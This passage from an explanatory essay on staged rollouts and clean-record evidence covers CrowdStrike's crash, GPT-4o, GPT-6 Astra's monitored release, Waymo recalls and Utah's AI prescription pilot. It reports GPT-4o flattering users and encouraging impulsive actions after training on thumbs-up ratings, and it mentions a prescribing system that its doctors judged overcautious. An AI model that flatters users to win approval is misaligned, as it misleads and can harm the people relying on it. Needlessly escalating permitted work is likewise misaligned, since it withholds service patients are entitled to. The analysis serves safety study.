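These precautions also limit what the canary can show. A month of good decisions on refunds under $50 does not validate the agent for refunds of $2,000, where customers may argue harder and fraud is more profitable. Raising the cap expands the agent's authority again and needs its own evidence. A one-day delay is also workable for refunds but not for urgent tasks such as repairing a failing server.

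### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

CrowdStrike's security program, called a sensor, runs deep inside the Windows operating system. A faulty update on 19 July 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a sensor version from February, which introduced a type of detection rule that could set conditions on 21 values, although the code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because every test rule accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never had to check that position. The first rules sent to customers also accepted anything there.

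One of the two new rules in July required a particular value in the 21st position. A checking program, written on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, approved the rule. The sensor supplied fewer, so it read past the end of the list when it looked for the 21st, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike (2024) wrote in its preliminary review that it had released the rules because of its earlier tests, its trust in the checking program and the success of previous rules.

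It did not try the July rules on a small group first. A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because affected computers crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor the relevant kind of event. But if the first group had contained one in a thousand of the computers that eventually crashed, 8,500 would still have failed, which is a good reason for a company to begin with its own machines.

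CrowdStrike distributed the file for 78 minutes before rolling back the update (VentureBeat, *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*). Computers still unaffected by then were no longer at risk, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, but the rollback did not restore those that had crashed. The company reported about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors back online on 29 July, ten days after the crash.

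CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a canary group and then to successively wider "rings" of computers, monitoring after each step. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or stay on a particular version of the rules. The sensor can also detect when a computer keeps crashing and automatically switch it to a safe mode, which addresses damage that withdrawing a file cannot.

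CrowdStrike sends these rules out quickly to protect customers against new attacks, so delaying them leaves computers in the last ring exposed for longer. But a short first stage is enough to catch a fault that crashes computers at once.

A canary release in February would not have caught the original mistake. The faulty sensor ran on customers' computers for months without trouble, and several sets of rules worked as intended, because nothing had yet used the 21st value. Those successes were evidence only about rules that did not use that value. CrowdStrike concluded that every new rule needs a staged release. The same applies to every new configuration change an agent makes, even if it has a long record of good ones.

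### GPT-4o and the wrong measure

OpenAI ran a limited live test before it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model first went through automated evaluations, safety checks and sessions with expert testers. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on separate groups, and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

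The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

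The test failed because it relied on user ratings. People often enjoy agreement, so a sycophantic model can earn good ratings. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, so judging the result by the same kind of rating was not an independent check on that training. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake, as larger samples did with the biased scorer in Lonkar's simulation.

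A longer test might have helped, because somebody who likes being told that a rash plan is brilliant may think differently a month later. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. But a longer test alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, and its A/B measures could not show the problem in enough detail.

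A slower release would have limited the damage. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a release to 1 per cent of them would have reached five million people. The problem became clear within three days of the first release, though perhaps only because so many people were using the model and comparing their experiences. The rollback restored the old model but could not reverse any decisions people had already made on the new one's advice.

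The developer Simon Willison thought the biggest failure was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers (Willison, 2025). OpenAI reached much the same view. It now says it will block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good, and it planned an extra early phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. For the online shop, this means the engineer on duty should be able to stop a canary when something looks wrong, even if every metric looks good.

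### GPT-6 Astra and selected customers

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because the danger was more obvious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

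OpenAI restricted both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could use it for. On 3 September, it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers received the strongest cybersecurity functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to defenders through a separate tier called Daybreak Blue. Starting with businesses would let them address vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI also staged the release of the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, giving it to selected customers before all approved ones, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

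This is a staged release, but only partly a canary. OpenAI chose the first users for their suitability, so they did not represent later users. *Path to Astra* also gives no figures for what would halt the expansion, though it does describe how individual tasks are stopped. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically interrupt activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the action, while a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's API stops.

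OpenAI could learn a lot from early users about safeguards that interrupted legitimate work, including defensive security work. The company expected some of these interruptions, and a professional whose task stops for no good reason is likely to complain at once. It could learn much less about misuse, because customers chosen for their trustworthiness would seldom include criminals. If the first 1,000 customers never attack anybody, that is weak evidence about the next million. A few days between stages is also very little time for an attack to come to light, since an intruder has good reason to hide it.

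Rollback offers little protection here. OpenAI can withdraw access to Astra, but it can't take back a working exploit someone has already copied, and the flaw stays open until the software's owner repairs it. The restriction on Astra's functions therefore matters more than the order in which customers received the model. It caps the harm, as a limit on refunds does, and it can stay in place after everyone has access to the rest of the model.

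Customers can stage the release again within their own organisations. In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes controls that let an organisation restrict Astra to approved websites and applications, require approval before consequential actions, and start with a limited configuration and expand it later. A hospital or an online shop can therefore run a canary release on its own work and judge the results by its own measures, independently of what OpenAI learned from the first customers.

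## How much a clean record proves

Suppose the operations agent makes 250 configuration changes during its canary release without a failure. The manager at the next promotion gate has to decide how low a failure rate this record supports, and whether the record is evidence about the changes the agent will make next.

### Three divided by the number of cases

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, and assume that the cases are independent and equally risky. The chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the manager can look for the p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

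(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 250 changes it is 1.2 per cent. If the engineers fail on 1 per cent of changes, this record can't show that the agent is as good as they are, since an agent with the same failure rate would get through 250 changes cleanly about 8 per cent of the time. The company needs 300 clean changes to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. With one failure in the record, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the company needs about 470 changes. If 200 of the 250 changes repeated the same safe setting, the company has far fewer than 250 independent cases.

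It takes a very long clean record to show that a disaster is rare. Americans driving on the road have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recounts Kalra and Paddock's (2016) calculation that a type of automated vehicle would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does at least as well. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to cover it. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

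Aviation rules set the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators therefore accept evidence that developers followed high-quality practices, rather than asking for statistical proof about design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, but usually for systems with less extreme requirements.

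### City miles and freeway miles

The limit of 3/n applies only to more cases of the same kind. If a share w of future cases is new, the overall failure rate is

(1 − w)p + wq

where p is the failure rate on familiar cases and q the rate on new ones. Past cases limit p but contain no information about q.

An invented robotaxi company's cars have driven 3 million miles on city streets without an injury crash, so p is at most 1 per million miles. The company now extends its operational design domain to freeways, which it expects to make up a fifth of its mileage. The table shows the highest overall rate, in crashes per million miles, for three possible values of q.

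| Freeway crash rate, q | After 3 million clean city miles | After 300 million clean city miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

A hundred times as much city driving hardly helps if the cars are bad on freeways. The company needs 600,000 clean freeway miles to bring the limit on q down to 5. The limits on p and q each hold with 95 per cent confidence, so the company can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

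Starting with a small share reduces the harm in the meantime. If freeways make up 1 per cent of the mileage, even a q of 20 adds only 0.2 crashes per million miles. But the company would have to drive 60 million miles in total to collect its 600,000 freeway miles. It should also keep the two records separate. Three million clean miles, with 1 per cent of them on freeways, would give a limit of 1 crash per million miles for the mixture but 100 for freeways alone.

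Failure rates can also vary within a domain that an operator already serves. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car moving between intersections and open road, at high or low speed, with or without a hazard that requires braking. Safety differs between these conditions, so a change in how often each occurs can change the accident rate even if the car stays the same. The model also separates serious accidents from minor ones at a threshold of 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A freeway fault may therefore be worse than a city fault even if it occurs no more often.

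### Adding what people knew beforehand

The 3/n rule leaves out everything people knew before the first live case. *Bayesian inference* includes that knowledge in a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Engineers can seldom justify a prior in that much detail, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only such partial statements and gives the most pessimistic result among all the priors that agree with them.

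Strong prior evidence reduces the mileage needed, but less than one might hope. According to Bishop and colleagues, if engineers were 90 per cent confident that their cars were a hundred times safer than the target of one death per 100 million miles, they would need 69 million miles instead of the 275 million.

Bishop and colleagues therefore suggest a more modest question. An operator deciding whether to run ten cars next month needs to know how likely the cars are to get through the month without an accident, not the lifetime death rate.

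Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let x be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden throughout the past cases. The operator now wants to run k times as many cases as it has already completed. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of at least one accident is

(1 − P) · x · (1 − xᵏ) / [ P + (1 − P) · x ]

Nobody knows x, so the conservative method uses the value that makes this chance highest. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, the worst x is about 0.7, and the formula gives a 6 per cent chance of an accident, so the operator can be 94 per cent confident of completing five times as many cases as before without one. This confidence doesn't depend on the number of past cases, so it applies to the next 500 trips after 100 clean ones and to the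 next 50,000 after 10,000.

Bishop and colleagues call this process *confidence bootstrapping*. Prior evidence justifies a small exposure, and its clean record justifies a larger one. In their example, a company is 80 per cent confident that its car's accident rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, and wants to be 90 per cent confident of avoiding an accident during testing. These figures allow a k of 3. After one clean month with one car, the company can run three cars for a month, then nine for another month. It then has 13 clean car-months, which justify another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

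If the fleet keeps growing, the clean record covers less calendar time. With k at 5, a year's record supports the next five years for a fixed fleet, but only about a year and a half if new vehicles join at a constant rate from the start. A sudden expansion shortens that period further. Bishop and colleagues simulated a two-year pilot of five vehicles, followed by ten new vehicles every month, and the period the record could support fell to 10 months. When only three vehicles a month joined during the first year of production, it never fell below 15.4 months.

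### When the calculation holds

The theorem assumes that every case has the same, independent risk of an accident, and that neither the system nor its use changes. It counts only accidents caused by the system's design. It also requires a record with no accidents, because a single accident removes all the confidence the record had provided. This requirement is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. Later it becomes too strict, since even an acceptable system will have an accident if it runs long enough.

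These conditions suit a driverless crane in a factory, where the work is simple and engineers avoid changing critical software. A simple safety monitor for such a machine could plausibly have no dangerous faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for automated cars, because they rely on imperfect machine learning. Bishop and colleagues can assume a very low failure rate instead of no faults, as in the example with nine cars, but the approximation works only for a limited distance. They consider their method suitable for the early testing of such cars and say that a long programme would need further evidence.

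The sandbox, the audit and the shadow test would all help determine P for the operations agent. But no formula turns their results into a number, and confidence based on careful development can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues point out that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system had a 100 per cent chance of destroying the rocket.

An old record can still count as evidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a car that has driven through a winter without failing and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 9 per cent of its summer driving, compared with 14 per cent in winter, so an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor also starts out 80 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer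 than one situation in 10,000, and wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000.

After 200 clean summer situations, the assessor can be 84.4 per cent confident in this claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises that to 89.9 per cent. Those 1,000 replace only about 120 summer ones, and the value of further winter driving levels off. This is also a favourable case, because the new conditions are probably easier. A company moving from city streets to freeways would need separate evidence before it could assume that freeways are probably easier too.

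### The risk people carry meanwhile

Confidence bootstrapping is weakest at the start. In the nine-car example, the first car has no record to build on, so only the 80 per cent prior supports its first month, and the worst-case chance of an accident is about 20 per cent. Growing slowly makes a common fault more likely to appear while the company has three cars on the road instead of 3,000, but it doesn't remove the initial doubt.

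Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) return to this doubt in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Suppose that a safety argument claims a failure rate no higher than a, that assessors have confidence c in the argument, and that the rate could be as high as b if the argument is wrong. The risk on the next case is then at most

c · a + (1 − c) · b

If an argument claims a risk of one in a billion, confidence in the argument is 99 per cent, and the risk is at most one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, then the upper limit on the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Claiming one in a trillion would barely change the limit, but raising confidence to 99.9 per cent would cut it by a factor of ten.

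When a safety claim might be wrong, accident-free operation lowers the upper limit on accident risk only slowly. If assessors have 80 per cent confidence in a claimed accident risk of one in 100,000, it takes 1,000 accident-free cases to bring that limit down to one in 10,000. People involved in those first 1,000 cases face more risk than officially claimed. Bishop and colleagues think regulators already take sensible precautions, such as introducing new systems in small numbers, but they also think stated risk figures should include the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

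### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the largest public record against which to test these ideas. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Waymo decides whether its system is safe enough. The company identifies hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each. Before deployment, it predicts performance from simulations and field operations. Afterwards, it compares the predictions with what happened on the road and revises both the system and the safety argument. This resembles confidence bootstrapping, but Ullrich and colleagues give no rule for how quickly the service may grow.

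In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported its first million *rider-only* miles, driven with nobody at the wheel. Those miles included two collisions of a kind that people would normally report to the police. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. It began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025.

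Later analyses covered 7.1 million, 56.7 million, 170.7 million and then 271 million miles. The increase to 7.1 million was about six times the mileage already driven, while the increase to 271 million was only 0.6 times. Waymo has therefore expanded more cautiously relative to its record, although the last step still added about 100 million miles. The theorem doesn't apply to Waymo's record, because the record contains crashes and the software keeps changing.

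Waymo reports that over the 271 million miles up to June 2026, it had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and about three for Waymo. Waymo may have been lucky to have only three, but the 95 per cent upper limit on its expected number is about 7.8, still 87 per cent below the human figure. If the human benchmark is right, chance can't explain most of the difference.

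The overall result has also been stable as the service spread. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an analysis of the first 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer crashes with reported injuries, and Waymo now gives 82 per cent. Deaths remain too rare for a firm conclusion, because human drivers would have had only about three over the whole distance, at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

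Waymo has a much shorter record in some cities, such as Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026. Even if it had had no serious-injury crashes there, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes would be 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles. The average human benchmark for Waymo's five cities is about 0.21. If that average fits Atlanta, the mileage there alone can't show that Waymo is safer than human drivers in that city.

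*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) allows a comparison of four cities. It combines estimates of the distance driven with the crashes, including minor ones, that Waymo reported to the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026.

| Area | Reported crashes | Estimated million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
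| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The Austin figure is probably too high because the estimates divide the mileage according to each city's share since driverless service began, which understates recent driving in newer markets. Even so, the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco suggests that a company can't simply apply one city's crash rate to the next.

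### Disputes over the human benchmark

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo answers the first by adjusting the benchmark. In 2023 it argued that fair comparisons should account for road type, traffic, weather and hours of operation, and count only events that human drivers would normally report. But Waymo's published comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it offers no evidence about whether the cars are safer than human drivers on other roads, such as freeways.

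Another concern is that Waymo supplies much of the evidence. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that these studies need mileage figures, which only some operators publish. In Waymo's favour, Quartz notes that the research has been peer-reviewed and that crash reports go to federal regulators. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports and also found substantial reductions. Liu and colleagues still see a need for systematic outside testing, because the details of companies' own tests are largely inaccessible.

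The average driver may also be too low a standard. Popov and colleagues expect that automated vehicles will have to do better than good drivers.

Comparisons for a single crash depend even more on their assumptions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. That comparison takes the approach speed of 17 as given, but a careful driver might have approached more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, is also investigating how the car should behave near schools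 at that time of day.

### The school-bus fault

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped and then drove on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's recall documents on the cause. Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so it could treat a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and move it out of the way.

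The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. Waymo received 12 citations in less than two months but reported no collisions. The fault could coexist with an excellent safety record because crash statistics don't count illegal passes that hurt nobody. The fault was also specific to certain software versions, so the millions of miles driven by earlier versions were poor evidence about it.

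A targeted test would have needed many cases. Waymo's safety chief told a local station that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that meant 2,000, there would have been about 16,000 in eight weeks, or one citation for every 1,300 encounters. Engineers would need about 4,000 realistic encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault this rare at least once. Violations were probably more common than citations, because police don't cite every one, so fewer encounters might have been enough.

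Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. By late January, Blad reports, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA had not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

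Those months without citations are encouraging, but they include the summer, when few school buses run. The useful numbers are how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally, cited or not. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses how to count evidence after a repair. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to discard the record and start the test again. Waymo's first repair is a good example of why.

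A fault that appears only in rare conditions can stay hidden even longer. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on faster roads the cars could slow down for standing water but not stop. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather the same day and recalled 3,791 vehicles, some built as early as March 2022. Years of driving on dry roads could not have shown how the cars would behave in a flood.

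## Granting, limiting and withdrawing authority

A person or institution has to decide how much authority a system's record of past cases justifies, and must be able to reverse that decision when the record no longer applies to the system or its work. Utah did much of this in public in 2026, after it allowed AI software from the company Doctronic to renew patients' prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

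### A sandbox that isolates nothing

Utah runs the pilot in what it calls a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce some of its rules. Real patients take the medicines, so mistakes can affect them, whereas a mistake in a technical sandbox, such as the copied servers on which the operations agent practises, has no effect outside it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that a 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive particular requirements for a limited time, so that it can test AI products and report to the legislature.

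The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the software only renews prescriptions and follows the agreed procedure. It also promises not to discipline a clinician whose name appears on such a renewal but who has had no direct contact with the patient. Other laws, including privacy laws, stay in force, and an injured patient can still sue.

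One clause does set a technical boundary by requiring Doctronic to keep its test systems separate from its live ones. That separation can't make a wrong renewal harmless, so patients' safety depends on the limits of the task and on doctors' reviews.

The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine and it is on a list of about 190 drugs. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any lab tests the drug requires. It sends straightforward renewals to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system, and passes unclear cases to a doctor. The patient or the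 pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

### The first 250 patients

The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors do | Can they stop a bad renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Yes |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Review every decision afterwards | No, but they can correct it |
| Three | All later patients | Review 5 to 10% of renewals each month | No, and they never see most of them |

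In phase one the software only advises, because nothing happens until a doctor approves. Phase two resembles a canary release, since the software itself acts, but only for a limited number of patients. However, phase two has no control group of patients whose own doctors renew their prescriptions as usual, so it can't show whether the software does better or worse than ordinary care.

Two press accounts describe the phases differently from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico article, describes doctors reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The figure in the agreement is the first 250 patients across all medications. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires doctors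 to review every case in that phase.

The first discrepancy greatly affects how much testing each drug gets. The drug list has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to eye drops, so a threshold of 250 for each class would require doctors to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Under the single threshold, 250 patients spread evenly over 190 drugs would average 1.3 per drug, and about three patients would be renewing apixaban or rivaroxaban, two blood thinners on the list. Real requests probably concentrate on a few common drugs, which would leave many others with no cases. If 250 independent cases produced no failures, the overall failure rate would be below about 1.2 per cent, but one drug could still have a much higher rate.

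The requirements for moving from phase one to phase two are also vague. The agreement lists three measures but sets no pass mark for any of them: how many eligible requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy's system. The licensing division later wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins, but without a number fixed beforehand, the state could treat 91 per cent agreement as either a pass or a failure.

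### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the same main percentages. The coverage describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size, so the last column below shows what the percentages would mean for a hypothetical 200 requests.

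| What the figure measures | Share | With 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for which the software recommended renewal | 72% | 144 |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor approved | 91% | 131 of 144 |
| Recommended renewals that the first or a second doctor approved | 97% | 140 of 144 |
| Requests passed to a doctor where the doctor agreed with that caution | 69% | 39 of 56 |

The 91 and 97 per cent figures therefore describe the same renewals. In the other 9 per cent, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In most of these, the second doctor thought the request unnecessary, which raised the total to 97 per cent.

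That procedure could only raise the figure, because the second doctor never looked at renewals the first had approved. If two doctors each independently objected to 9 per cent of renewals, at least one of them would approve 99 per cent, but both would approve only 83 per cent. The 91 per cent figure is the better measure of how often the software agrees with a doctor. If it came from 144 renewals, chance alone would make it uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way.

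The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, makes a more useful comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other. This is a sensible standard for a task on which doctors differ. However, the doctors relied on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about stomach pain, both doctors would see a record without that information and might both approve. They also knew what the software had recommended, which a silent trial would have hidden from them.

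The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary in which Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, pointed out that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, but its updates report no findings yet, so the published agreement rates are still the company's own.

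Doctronic also rated the risk in cases where its doctors disagreed with the software, and the highest rating was "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months after launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

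About seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one. That delay is mildly reassuring, since the company had told reporters it expected to move soon to automated refills. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and the agreement could be extended once, by up to 12 months. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published in early November, reports that the state has kept the programme but mentions neither an extension nor a new phase.

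### What the critics wanted

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose, develop side effects or start a drug that interacts with the first. The state refused the next day, replying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if safety fell short. It also described the board's role as advisory.

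This was a good answer to the risk in April, but it depends on phase one and would lapse when phase two began. The American College of Physicians objected to that later phase, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe and effective, with proper oversight and reporting of harm. Adopting that condition would put a real promotion gate at the end of phase one while letting the supervised work continue.

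Other critics thought the state should have required more evidence before the first patient. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, company scientists wrote the study and nobody outside the company had reviewed it. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on refills up front.

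Bressman's objection seems right about the study, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether last year's prescription still suits a patient. Phase one could supply the missing data at fairly low risk, provided the reviewing doctors were attentive. A silent trial could have supplied much of that data at even lower risk.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejects the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work, because a clinician may need to notice overdue tests or a change in the patient's condition. Doctronic argued in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the software should have to see a patient's existing health record, and compared the software's information with what clinicians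 across the country routinely have when they renew. Both sides may be right, because Public Citizen describes how renewals should work, while Doctronic describes how they often do. To choose between the software and current practice, the state would need to know how often ordinary renewals go wrong and how often patients miss doses because they cannot get a renewal.

The agreement requires Doctronic to protect the state from claims and lets patients keep their legal remedies, but Mello noted that Doctronic's own terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The state has since had the terms updated to clarify liability. The company also has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the software to the same standard as a physician. Insurance can compensate a patient, but it doesn't replace professional discipline, which the state has agreed not to pursue against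 a clinician whose only part in the renewal is lending their name.

Federal oversight remains unsettled because states regulate the practice of medicine while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives consider the software part of medical practice, and would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the software now falls under the FDA's jurisdiction. In January the agency said the matter was outside its remit, and by July it had authorised no AI chatbot. Utah's AI office decided to handle the state's part and let the FDA decide its own role.

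### Approving changes in advance

The state's review and the doctors' agreement do not cover future versions of the software. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool considerably without the scrutiny it faced at first. An obvious change for Doctronic would be to have its software approve more cases. Its doctors thought the software was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system this way.

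Tuning would create a new version, so if Doctronic tuned the system after 200 patients, only the last 50 reviews in phase one would cover the version going into phase two. The agreement counts total patients rather than patients per version, so the company could reach 250 without testing any single version on that many.

The FDA has a procedure for this problem in the devices it does regulate. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer obtain approval for specified future changes when it applies for approval of the device itself. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. They have three parts:

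- A description of each change the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together.

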